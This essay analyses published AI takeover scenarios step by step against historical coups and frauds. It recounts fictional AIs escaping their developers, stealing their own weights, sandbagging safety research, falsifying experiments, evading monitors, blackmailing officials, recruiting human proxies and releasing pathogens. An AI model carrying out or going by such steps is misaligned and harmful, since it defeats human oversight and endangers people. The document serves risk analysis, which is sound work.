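# AI takeover scenarios compared step by step with historical seizures of power

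## The question and the method of comparison

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system gains decisive control over people against their will. None has happened, but writers on AI risk have published scenarios, as stories or outlines, of how one might. In a typical scenario, the AI escapes the control of the company that built it, obtains money and computers, finds people to act for it, and reaches a position from which nobody can remove it. People have stolen money, hired agents, bribed officials, spread propaganda and seized power stations, and courts and historians have recorded how they did it. Other parts of the scenarios have no human precedent, such as making a working copy of oneself. The question is which parts of a takeover people have already carried out in some form, which parts nobody has, and what the answer implies about an AI system that learned most of what it knows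 from human writing.

The systems are mostly language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A developer trains a model on an enormous body of writing, called the training text, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. The weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model, so scenarios in which an AI escapes usually include someone or something copying the file. The computers are racks of specialised chips called GPUs, and people in the field call the whole supply of processing power "compute". An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and that takes many actions in a row towards a goal instead of only answering questions.

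The worked example below is a scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The scenario's AI, Sable, is not quite a present-day language model. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it has a lasting memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks as one mind across 200,000 GPUs. When AI in Context retold the story on video, it replaced most of these features with those of existing models because it thought more capable versions of current technology might be dangerous enough.

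According to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of their story illustrative and predict only the ending. Defence planners use scenarios in a similar way, preparing for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI the same way. A wrong detail therefore does little harm to a scenario, but a step that no person or machine could carry out does much more, because planners have little reason to prepare for a scenario that cannot get past that step.

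### The dispute over world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, is among the best-known sceptics. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Asked about the incident, LeCun said that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the closed test environments around them leaked. His answer addresses motive and blame but does not dispute that the agents were able to break in.

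LeCun's other objection concerns ability. He holds that language models lack a world model, which he defined in an April 2026 lecture as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). An agent with a world model can plan before it acts. It feeds each predicted state back in with another imagined action, follows several chains of actions to their ends, and picks the chain that finishes closest to the goal. LeCun told the audience that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

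On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, he argued that agents mostly reproduce plans from their training. A person asked to imagine turning a cube by 90 degrees manipulates a mental picture without words. On his account, a language model has no such inner workspace and no built-in way to search through possible solutions. Engineers have to add the search from outside, by having the model write many answers and a second system choose among them. In a press interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), he said that language models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do.

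In 2025 LeCun described language models as good at retrieval but unable to find new solutions to new problems. The second claim has held up poorly, because AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before. In Seoul in October 2026, he credited the method with excellent results in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said it was weak in the physical world. There is still no car that drives itself everywhere, he said, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. The talk is reported in 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). This distinction matters because takeover scenarios involve both fraud, hacking and persuasion, which happen largely in text and code, and laboratories, factories and armed force, which do not.

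A further argument extends LeCun's position. A chess program can become superhuman by playing itself millions of times, because the rules fix what each move does and checkmate is easy to recognise. An AI cannot practise takeover this way. It has no examples of successful AI takeovers to learn from, real attempts take time and resources, and a failed one warns everybody. Simulated attempts would need an accurate model of how banks, police, governments and rival companies respond, which is what the sceptic thinks is missing. So a language model might repeat many moves from its training, such as a phishing email or a forged invoice, and still be unable to carry out a long plan that has no precedent and allows no second try.

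The reply is that most steps in a takeover would be familiar ones. Holden Karnofsky made an early version of this argument in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He considers only whether AI systems could overpower people, not why they would want to. He assumes they can do what a skilled person can do from a computer, but not that they have superhuman intelligence. Such systems could earn money by trading, win over human allies through deception, threats or honest offers of a better deal later, and have those allies rent servers and property in the allies' own names. Karnofsky notes that customers can rent servers without appearing in person. The AIs in his scenario would also behave well until their chance came, much as a discontented population delays revolt until it can act together.

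The moves in that list are old, but an AI takeover could involve an unprecedented number of participants. Karnofsky supposes that training a human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that running it takes about 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or some 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Much of the reply's force depends on this calculation, and a sceptic may fairly object that a plot with several hundred million perfectly loyal members is itself new. Both sides can agree that a model can write a convincing begging letter. They disagree about what a takeover would require beyond tasks of that kind, and history can help identify those requirements.

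### Comparisons with whole events

Writers who use history to study AI takeover have mostly compared it with one large event. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean, in which small forces gained control over far larger populations. He wrote that he is not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI.

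Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, did something similar for six risks. For each, Chin traced a pathway from an initial hazard to the final harm and named one historical event as an analogy. Chin compared biological and other mass-casualty weapons to the 2001 anthrax letters, and cyberattack to the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. Chin compared gradual loss of control to the 2010 Flash Crash, environmental harm to the depletion of the ozone layer, and rivalry between states to the Cold War. The analogy for sudden loss of control, which Chin equated with AI takeover, was the 1973 coup in Chile.

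On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Allende's coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 percent only six months earlier, but the military still turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. Chin concludes that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with other aims, that the victims may see few signs beforehand, and that the result is hard to undo. Chin notes that people carried out the whole coup, unlike in an AI takeover, though a capable AI might one day organise something similar from a distance.

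The analogy is a useful reminder that governments can fall in a day, but it is much weaker as evidence about AI. Chin's pathway, taken from a work of fiction, runs from a superintelligent AI, through the making of biological weapons and drones, to human extinction. Nothing in it resembles what happened in Santiago. The Chilean officers already commanded armed men inside the country who were used to obeying them, so they did not need to invent a weapon or hide on a rented server. An AI at the start of a scenario commands nobody, and the interesting question is whether it could acquire that kind of obedience over the internet. Comparing the two events as wholes leaves this question out, because the coup and the takeover look alike only at the end.

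Chin makes no large claim for the pairings. The paper is a framework for managing risk, and Chin acknowledges that each pathway is a single possible story with no probability attached. But a whole coup is too large a unit to compare, because it includes some things that an AI could do and others that it could not. A single judgment about the whole coup doesn't show which are which.

### Grading single steps

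We therefore compare the scenarios with history one step at a time. A step is one action that changes what the AI can do next, such as obtaining money or servers, or finding a person willing to sign a lease. For each step, we look for a precedent, meaning a documented case in which people did the same kind of thing, and give the step a grade.

A match is a case in which people carried out the step under conditions that an AI could share. A partial match resembles the step but depended on something the AI lacks, such as a body or an army, or lacked something the AI has, such as the ability to work in a thousand places at once. A step is unmatched when no human case turns up at a useful level of detail. These grades are this reference's own judgments, not those of the scenario writers, and someone else with the same cases might well grade a few steps differently.

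For each precedent, we ask whether anyone has done the same thing before. One good case is enough to show that it is possible, because banks, guards and neighbours failed to prevent it at least once. We also ask whether anyone did it remotely and with few resources, since an AI that has just escaped has a network connection and whatever it can earn or steal. Chile matches on the first question but only partially on the second, and the same will be true of many famous seizures of power.

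The last question is whether the move is described in a text that a model could have been trained on. The answer does not alter the grade, but it connects the history to LeCun's argument. If agents do little more than reproduce plans from their training, they could carry out a fraud that prosecutors have laid out in a public indictment, but not an equally successful one that no one ever wrote down. Such texts can also describe moves with no historical precedent, since engineers and novelists have written about many things that no plotter has done.

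### The level of description

Whether a step has a precedent depends to an awkward degree on how one words it. For example, after Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, it needs somewhere to run. According to SuperSummary, it gets the use of 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms.

The wording of a step determines which historical cases match it. If this step is recorded as "gets resources", every thief and shopkeeper in history is a precedent, so a match is uninformative. "Steals digital money to rent servers" is better because it matches some real cases and not others, and we can examine how those cases went. Most people who steal cryptocurrency want to spend it on something else, but some online criminals, working at a distance and without much capital, use stolen funds to rent servers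 for sending spam or hosting fake bank websites. If the description includes the purpose, "rents servers to run itself", no human case matches. A criminal uses a rented server as a tool and remains a person whom the police can arrest, whereas Sable runs on the server, out of its maker's sight, and can run more of itself by renting more servers.

All three wordings are true. A believer in takeover can use the first to claim that everything in the story has happened before, and a sceptic can use the third to claim that nothing has. Finer detail does not settle the matter, because the most detailed descriptions, such as "Sable sends an email" or "Sable fills in a form", again have historical precedents.

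A step is an action that changes what the AI can do next, so its description needs only the details whose removal would change what comes next. It can leave out which currency Sable steals, but it has to say that Sable runs on the servers, because the rest of the plot depends on that. It is then fair to divide the step where the precedents stop. This gives three steps: stealing money online, renting computers under a false name, and starting a copy of oneself on those computers. The first has good human matches and people also do the second, but the third has no match, so the human record is evidence only for the first two.

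Even with careful wording, the tally of matches will be biased upward, because the scenarios' authors write for human readers. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge as much in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a note on the book's website. They could have had Sable leap to superintelligence almost at once, but they thought readers would find so fast a story harder to believe, so they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from among those they found plausible. A plot that readers can follow is likely to consist of things that people do. Even if eight in ten of a story's steps have precedents, a real system might take a route with fewer.

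### From single steps to a sequence

Even if every step had a clear historical match, the scenario as a whole would still have none. The thief who emptied the exchange, the spymaster who ran the agents and the colonel who took the radio station were different people in different countries, and most of them stopped when they had what they wanted. A takeover requires one actor to carry out every step in order, turn the gains from each step into something the next can use, and keep anyone from connecting the steps in the meantime. Linking the steps is additional work, and the record of a single crime seldom includes it.

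A hypothetical plan illustrates the size of the gap. If it has ten steps, each with an even and independent chance of success, all ten succeed with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. But the AI in these scenarios rarely depends on a single route. Sable, for example, has three ways to steal its weights and four to get its chips. If every step has three independent routes, each with an even chance of success, a step fails only when all three routes fail, which happens one time in eight. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.875¹⁰, about one in four.

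Both calculations assume independence, which is a weak assumption. A failed bank fraud can lead investigators to a successful cryptocurrency theft, so one failure can close off several routes. Successes also cluster, because an AI that can deceive one company can probably deceive the next. Historical cases can give a rough sense of how often a single kind of step succeeds, but they provide very little evidence of how strongly the steps depend on each other when one actor attempts them all.

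LeCun's objection is strongest at the joins between steps. A model can learn from court records how a fraud works. But to choose a fraud that will still be paying for servers when investigators arrive, it has to work out the results of a combination of actions that nobody has tried.

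## What the published scenarios say the AI does

Published AI takeover scenarios include a short story, the middle chapters of a book, a website with charts and footnotes, and outlines of a few paragraphs. This comparison takes its steps from six of them. Each describes what the AI does step by step, and in each the AI pursues its own goals. Scenarios in which a person seizes power, such as a general who takes over a country with the help of obedient machines, are excluded.

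Requiring concrete moves rules out most accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which governments, firms and households hand more and more decisions to AI systems until people no longer have an effective say. These accounts mostly contain no seizure to compare with a robbery or coup. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a borderline case among the other ways Yudkowsky and Soares say their story could have begun. AI works its way into the economy over years, people patch its misbehaviour as it appears, and on some ordinary Tuesday the world's AIs become able to cut humanity out if they try. The case is borderline because it has a point at which takeover becomes possible but describes hardly any moves.

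The six scenarios share an outline that goes back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI improves itself, prepares in secret while it appears to cooperate, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom focused more on the abilities such an AI would have than on the steps it would take, and later writers filled in the steps. They disagree first about whether the AI needs to escape.

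### Plots that begin with an escape

In Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI system gets both its motive and its methods from its training text. A researcher starts an experiment and leaves the system running while he goes out. The system learns by earning reward on a huge range of tasks, one of which is predicting text from the web. Some of that text describes an evil AI called Clippy that wants to make paperclips. The system notices that its own situation fits the description, gives a tiny probability to being Clippy, and works out that Clippy would collect an enormous reward by seizing control of its own scoring. It begins to choose what Clippy would choose, and takes each such choice as further evidence that it is Clippy.

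The plot takes about a month and begins when Clippy gets out by SQL injection, an old trick in which an attacker types database commands into a badly written web form. Clippy copies its weights to the computer it has broken into, finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency that lets it create coins, sells them, and spends several hundred million dollars on rented computers. When a cloud company wants to speak to the customer, Clippy makes a video call with a synthetic face. It then uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to take over about a billion devices. It ruins the reputations of security researchers with forged hateful posts, blackmails other people with their private files, and sends hijacked drones to destroy a supercomputer whose AI has started raising the alarm. A stronger successor, trained across the stolen machines, uses nanomachines against the human population.

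Clippy hurries because it does not know whether its makers have noticed the escape. A patient approach over years or decades would have the best chance of success if they have not, but if they have, the only copy of Clippy could be lost at any moment. Gwern calls rushing an understandable mistake, because nobody had noticed.

In a shorter story, posted to an online forum, the AI starts with theft and copies itself only when it hits a technical limit. Magma, a fictional American company, registers a real firm, AI Test LLC, and trains a language model with live internet access to maximise the firm's profit. After weeks of slow dealings with people, the model robs a small Nigerian bank. The theft earns more than anything it has tried before, so training strengthens whatever led to it. The model knows from news reports that some hackers have made billions of dollars, and from biographies of successful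 people that money is a large part of power. Like Clippy, it takes part of its plan from its reading, but its aim of making a profit comes from the task Magma set.

Magma's system limits how many web requests the model can send, so the model hacks into a data centre in Montana and starts a second copy there. Engineers start investigating the odd traffic about 20 hours after the first hack. They switch off the original, but persuading officials to cut off the data centre takes another eight hours, and investigators later find more copies in China, Iran and Europe. Those copies offer the Chinese and Iranian governments help against the United States in exchange for computing power. They also threaten people with stolen information and bury news of the hacking under memes and faked videos. A few epidemics break out, for reasons the story leaves open. Hired workers build robots, and the AI starts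 killing the remaining people so that nothing can interfere with the balance in AI Test's bank account.

Sable, the AI of Yudkowsky and Soares, prepares its escape far more carefully. It starts without an internet connection, working overnight on mathematical problems set by its developer, Galvanic. Its reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitoring no longer recognises. Sable knows that in the morning the engineers will train it further on whatever thoughts led to good answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while it solves the problems. When the engineers train it on those thoughts, they build its plan into every later copy. In passages from the book quoted by AI in Context, Sable could also have proved the Riemann hypothesis that night but held back to avoid drawing attention.

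Galvanic's business customers then run copies of Sable on their own networks, and the copies start to work together. They steal Sable's weights and find chips to run them on, and one unmonitored copy directs the rest. That copy tries to make itself more intelligent but gives up because further training might change its aims. According to SuperSummary, it instead breaks back into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a forthcoming public model, with a version of its own design. Galvanic then distributes that version to the public.

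Almost everything the AI does over the next two months is something people also do. Copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams, and take remote freelance jobs, using generated video to get through the interviews. They build up social media personalities with people as the public face, try to influence lobbyists, and supply criminal groups with software. One human helper keeps advanced robots in a remote barn. To get into biological laboratories, Sable bribes researchers, funds questionable institutes abroad, and promotes laboratory automation. After three more months, it begins to sabotage competing AI projects by corrupting their training runs, stirring up scandals, setting researchers against their employers, and introducing small flaws into new chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection.

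Sable starts a plague to stop laboratories from developing rival AIs. It builds a specialised version of itself to design a virus, and a researcher in San Francisco makes the virus, believing it will cure several diseases. Infection feels like a mild cold and about a month later causes twelve kinds of cancer. Each patient needs a personal treatment that Sable-mini can work out in an hour, so the world gives all its GPUs to Sable-mini, leaving none for rival AIs. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and robots gradually take over the work of the dead. Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself until its third year, when people already depend on it. It then becomes a superintelligence, develops molecular machines and lets the oceans boil to cool its reactors.

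### Plots in which the AI stays inside

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI models that do its research. The fourth, Agent-4, ends up with aims that differ from the company's. Kokotajlo had written the essay on Cortés and Pizarro five years earlier, but Agent-4 behaves more like a courtier than a conquistador. It does not break out of the data centre, because OpenBrain already gives it computers, work and growing trust, and it will have the chance to design its own successor. It holds back on the research that might expose it and plans to make the successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

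The company catches Agent-4 when researchers add random noise to it and its performance on some safety research improves, which suggests that it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the memo, and the government joins a committee to oversee the company. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

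From this point, Agent-5 gains influence within institutions. It learns from the company's internal messages what kind of evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, arranges favours between them, and perhaps blackmails an especially stubborn official when it is certain nobody will find out. By the end of 2027 it might be able to stage an open coup, but people could still shut it down, so it keeps to office politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't give it the power to talk anyone into anything. They think the scenario would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. A historian could therefore look for precedents for this part of the scenario without first deciding what superhuman persuasion would be like.

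In 2028 Agent-5 warns the American military about terrifying Chinese weapons, and the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the Americans. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and the usual regulations do not apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then propose peace, and a joint successor replaces them. It is supposedly devoted to both nations but really carries out a bargain between the AIs. It waits until 2030, when people have become an obstacle to its building work, then quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological agents and triggers them with a chemical spray.

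Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combines the inside route with an escape in his story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025). His AI, U3, first takes over the company that made it. It plants malware in the code that engineers copy to each new machine, and it falsifies experiments so that useless lie detectors for AI look promising and good ones look worthless. It also leaves a false trail so that it can blame an outside hacker if anyone finds the malware. It then passes a compressed copy of itself to an informant for Israeli intelligence, and within months it is running in data centres in Israel, China and Russia. It reaches the open internet through a carelessly configured Russian server, earns money by remote work, trading and scams, and builds up the equivalent of 10,000 high-end Nvidia chips in hidden clusters.

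With that money U3 founds biotechnology companies with real boards and staff. Laboratory workers who take instructions through earbuds believe they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but they are making a mould out of mirror life, a still hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. No animal would be immune to the mould. Before releasing it, U3 provokes a war between the United States and China. It plants a memo that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan and feeds Beijing a matching lie. It also phones an American warship, imitating a commander's voice and giving valid authentication codes, to order a strike. The war uses up most of both countries' conventional long-range missiles. U3 then releases the mould and other pathogens at airports around the world, while recruits from cults and criminal gangs, vaccinated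 in advance, staff its hidden bases. Russia surrenders in exchange for vaccines and crops. About 3 percent of humanity survives, and U3 eventually houses the survivors under glass domes.

Clymer presents the scenario as a nightmare, not a forecast, and interrupts it to discuss its weak point. He was 22, had not seriously studied biology since high school, and was trying to imagine what weapon an AI far smarter than him would invent. He writes that his guesses are probably far off.

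In Karnofsky's outline, the AIs might set up a headquarters on property that their human allies hold for them, or on the developer's own machines, where they would fake the signs of ordinary work. The headquarters can then grow until governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small armed states. Karnofsky also describes a version in which a cautious world runs very few AIs. A single AI hacks enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits some helpers and uses the proceeds to expand. To an outsider, the operation looks like a group of people who rent a lot of computers for trading.

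### Which steps recur

The table compares the six scenarios across ten kinds of step. A dash means the scenario contains no such step or does not depend on it.

| Step | Sable | *AI 2027* | Clymer | Karnofsky | Magma story | Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Theft, scams, freelance work | Company and investors pay | Remote jobs, trading, scams | Trading, research | Bank hacking, trading | Cryptocurrency flaw and theft |
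| Proxies | Public faces, keeper of the barn | Officials, factory workers | Laboratory staff, spies, cultists | Allies who rent servers and property | Governments, hired builders | A few go-betweens |
| Bribery or blackmail | Both | Favours, perhaps blackmail | Blackmail of Chinese aides | Threats and promises | Threats using stolen data | Blackmail with private files |
| Propaganda | Social media, lobbyists | Lobbying, control of media | Forged intelligence | — | Memes, faked videos | Forged posts, radicalisation |
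| Infrastructure | The world's GPUs, robot factories | Factories, armed forces | Data centres, military communications | Servers, drones | Data centres | A billion devices |
| Self-copying | Stolen weights, Sable-mini | Company makes the copies | Copies passed to spies | Hacked or rented servers | Four regions in days | Across hijacked devices |
| Speed | Plans overnight | A century of thought in six months | 1,000 times a human expert | — | Outruns officials | Done in about a month |
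| Coordination among copies | One copy directs the rest | 400,000 share a memory | Secret signals between copies | Wait, then act together | Parent instructs the others | Copies pool what they learn |
| New weapons | Virus | Biological agents, drones | Mirror-life mould | Possible | Robots, unexplained epidemics | Nanomachines |
| Action against rival AIs | Sabotage | A bargain and a merger | Replacement by imitations | — | — | Destruction by drone |

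In all six scenarios, people act for the AI and copies of the AI work together. Pressure on individuals is nearly as common, although in *AI 2027* the blackmail is only a possibility. Copying outside the developer's control occurs in five of the six. Theft is not always necessary, since Agent-5 steals no money and Karnofsky's AIs could earn theirs honestly. All six scenarios therefore rely on both steps familiar from crime and politics and steps that no human plotter could attempt.

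This agreement is weaker evidence than six independent accounts would be, because the writers belong to a fairly small community and read one another. Gwern's page, for example, recommends an essay by Yudkowsky. If one influential story has an AI rent servers with stolen cryptocurrency, later stories may copy it. The recurring steps are the ones that people who think about takeover find natural, and they may not be the ones an AI would find useful.

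The plots tend to become vaguer where they leave the computer, which is also where LeCun thinks language models are weak. Gwern describes Clippy's hacking closely and compares it with real software flaws, but spends about a paragraph on the nanomachines and does not say how the first ones came to exist. The Magma story explains how the model gets round a limit on web requests, but gives no cause for its epidemics. In the Sable plot, the virus spreads with the help of an inattentive security monitor and some neighbours playing the bagpipes. *AI 2027* handles the move into the physical world best, since people willingly build the factories themselves over two years, but its plot needs governments to go on cooperating for all that time.

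The scenarios differ most in how the AI deals with rival AIs. Sable sabotages them, Agent-5 makes a deal with its one serious competitor, U3 replaces the weaker ones and leaves the well-defended ones alone, and Karnofsky assumes that the AIs will side with each other.

### A plan without new technology

In 2023 a writer on AI risk tried to find out which part of a takeover people actually doubt. The writer asked followers on Twitter to imagine an AI that is smarter and much faster than people, is loose on the internet, can copy itself and aims to kill everyone. The AI could not improve its own intelligence and could not invent anything fundamentally new. It had to follow what the writer called a "very basic plan", which in slightly shortened form ran as follows:

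1. Get resources, including a lot of money.
2. Get people to do things, for money or for other reasons.
3. Accomplish things in the world through them.
4. Stop other superintelligent AIs from existing.
5. Accumulate more power.
6. Repeat the earlier steps as needed.
7. Survive being noticed, because people do not shut down the internet or ban computers.
8. Have its people take control.
9. Automate the infrastructure.
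10. Kill everyone.

For each step, respondents assumed the earlier ones had worked and said whether this one was more than 90 percent likely to work, would probably work, or probably would not. They could also look at the results without answering. Almost nobody doubted that such an AI could make money or hire people. The fourth step divided them most, with 43.7 percent thinking it would work and 48.6 percent thinking it would not. On the plan as a whole, 34.1 percent thought the AI was favoured and 49.1 percent thought it was not. Of those who took a side, about two in five considered the AI favoured.

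The writer agreed that the plan depends on the fourth step, because any other AIs of similar ability can fight back, perhaps on behalf of people. If there are none, the AI can take as long as it likes over everything else.

The poll is nearly worthless as a measure of public opinion because the respondents were one commentator's followers. Some of them also didn't answer the question as set. About a third doubted the last step, although by then the AI was supposed to control the world, have almost unlimited resources and no longer need people. The writer concluded that largely the same 30 percent had doubted each of the last five steps, probably because they rejected the premise that a machine could be so capable. The poll does show that people who accept most of the premise still hesitate over how the AI would deal with rivals, but not over how it would get money or hire help.

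In discussion, the writer met the objection that if people could carry out these moves but have not, perhaps an AI could not either. The writer replied that human plotters have little time, cannot be in two places at once, struggle to find partners who will not betray them, and fear retaliation. An AI with loyal copies would have fewer of these problems. But the writer also admitted to being puzzled that people do not exploit the weaknesses of modern society far more often, and a reader answered that a theory unable to explain this is missing something central. Societies may be fragile but not yet have faced a competent attacker, or they may have defences that neither the writer nor the reader could see. A list of steps cannot settle which is true, but historical cases in which people tried some of those steps can help.

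### Multiplying the steps

Even with much better odds than the even chances used earlier, a plan of ten independent steps is likely to fail. If each step works nine times in ten, which is generous for a bank robbery, let alone a plague, all ten succeed about 35 percent of the time. For twenty steps the figure is about 12 percent. A story that feels more convincing with every added detail thus becomes less likely with every added detail. (The 35 percent happens to lie close to the poll's 34.1 percent, but the poll counted people and not chances.)

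Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *One Extinction Scenario*, another note on their website, that each choice in the story may seem plausible by itself, but that a few such choices make the particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to be full of strange details that no reader would believe. They reply that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one path, while they are predicting an outcome that many different paths lead to.

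The book compares the AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. SuperSummary quotes the argument that nobody needs to foresee the program's moves to know who will win. The comparison explains the logic well but assumes the point in dispute. People are sure of Stockfish because they have watched it and its predecessors win many games under fixed rules, but nobody has watched an AI take over anything comparable to a country. Confidence that the paths converge therefore needs another basis. Yudkowsky and Soares say as much, and they rest their case on the general arguments in the first part of the book.

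Another reply is that the steps may not be independent. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35 percent when they are independent, but it can be anywhere from zero to 90 percent depending on how they are connected. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that the AI is very capable, in which case each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and a 15 percent chance that it is not, in which case each step succeeds 39 times in 100. Each step still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the whole plan succeeds about 77 percent of the time, because an AI good enough for the first step is usually good enough for the rest. Connections can also work against the AI, as in the Magma story, where the engineers found the second copy by reading the first one's traffic.

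Neither reply helps with the step that every path must include, which is leaving people unable to resist. Having several ways to steal money only protects the plan against the failure of one theft. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questions this step in *AI 2027*. According to the summary of his argument in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he considers the AI's tools for this step (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) and judges that success with them is "far from a slam dunk", partly because people would have better defensive technology by then. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* answers that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any that people can think of, and that the defences would themselves come from AIs, which by that stage in the story are all on the same side.

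The first half of that answer cannot be tested, since it could be used to answer any objection to any plot. The second half is more interesting because it makes the AI's success depend entirely on an earlier step. Buterin's defences fail only if no capable AI is still willing to build them, and the poll's respondents doubted this when they questioned the removal of rivals. *AI 2027* removes the obstacle through a secret bargain between two AIs, and Sable does so through sabotage and a plague. If the bargain broke down, or one well-guarded military laboratory kept a loyal AI running, both plots would need a new route at a point where few are available.

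The sceptic's multiplication of probabilities is therefore best limited to the steps that every route requires. These scenarios probably have few such steps. The AI needs people to cooperate until machines can replace them, its copies have to stay on one side, and it has to deal with rival AIs. If each of these three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 73 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 12.5 percent. With so few steps, the result depends much more on the chance assigned to each step than on the number of steps, and the scenarios provide no evidence about those chances.

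## Historical cases of fraud, hired proxies and bribery

Almost nobody in the 2023 poll doubted that a capable AI could get money and hire people. Both steps have good historical precedents, some of them close to what an AI with a network connection could do. Bribery has precedents too, but in the famous cases the briber already controlled an army or a secret police force.

### Money

In 1924 the Portuguese businessman Artur Alves dos Reis, imprisoned in Oporto for embezzlement and illegal arms dealing, studied how his country issued money. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) reports that he learned that the Bank of Portugal, a private company with the sole right to issue banknotes, could order notes in secret without entering them in its books. No department checked whether two notes carried the same number. Reis estimated that he could add 300 million escudos,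 about £3 million, without arousing suspicion.

Reis forged an order for banknotes rather than the notes themselves, because Waterlow and Sons, a London printing firm, already made genuine ones for the bank. A false contract on official stamped paper appeared to give him authority to have notes printed for a secret loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. A Dutch associate, Karel Marang, took the papers to London in December 1924. Sir William Waterlow, the firm's chairman, wanted to hear from the bank's governor first, but sent his enquiry through Marang, and Reis forged the governor's reply. Waterlow then printed 500-escudo notes from the bank's own plates, and Marang delivered them under diplomatic privilege. When the bank later sued the printer, its lawyer called Marang's story incredible and said the plot was full of "leaks and holes", according to the 1930 newspaper report *Ex-Lord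 Mayor of London Sued by Bank of Portugal*.

Reis spent 200,000 of the notes, worth £1,007,963 or 0.88 percent of Portugal's GDP. *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925* (Bull, 1997) puts the illicit notes that Waterlow delivered at about 16.5 percent of all notes in circulation. Reis hired freelance currency dealers to help get rid of them and founded a bank to handle the rest. He also began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, because only that bank could start proceedings against people who counterfeited its notes. Booker, writing for the Algarve History Association, says he needed 45,000 voting shares. He had 10,000 by November 1925, so Wigan's remark that he came very close to buying the bank seems exaggerated. By then journalists at the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* were suspicious, and they exposed him on 5 December.

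Reis is a rare example of a criminal who planned how each step would make the next one possible. He had done this before on a smaller scale. Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case* describes how he bought control of an Angolan railway company with postdated cheques and then used the company's own cash to cover them. In 1925 he used the forged contract to get the notes and the notes to pay for a bank, which was supposed to secure him immunity from prosecution. The plan failed at this last stage, when he was still some 35,000 shares short.

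The case is a partial match. An AI could forge the contract and the governor's letter, and answer an enquiry that the victim had sent through the wrong person. It could not call on Sir William with a letter of introduction or carry crates of paper across Europe. Reis needed partners for that, but they did not need to know the full extent of the plan, and none of them did. In his prison journal he called one of them, José Bandeira, a blind collaborator.

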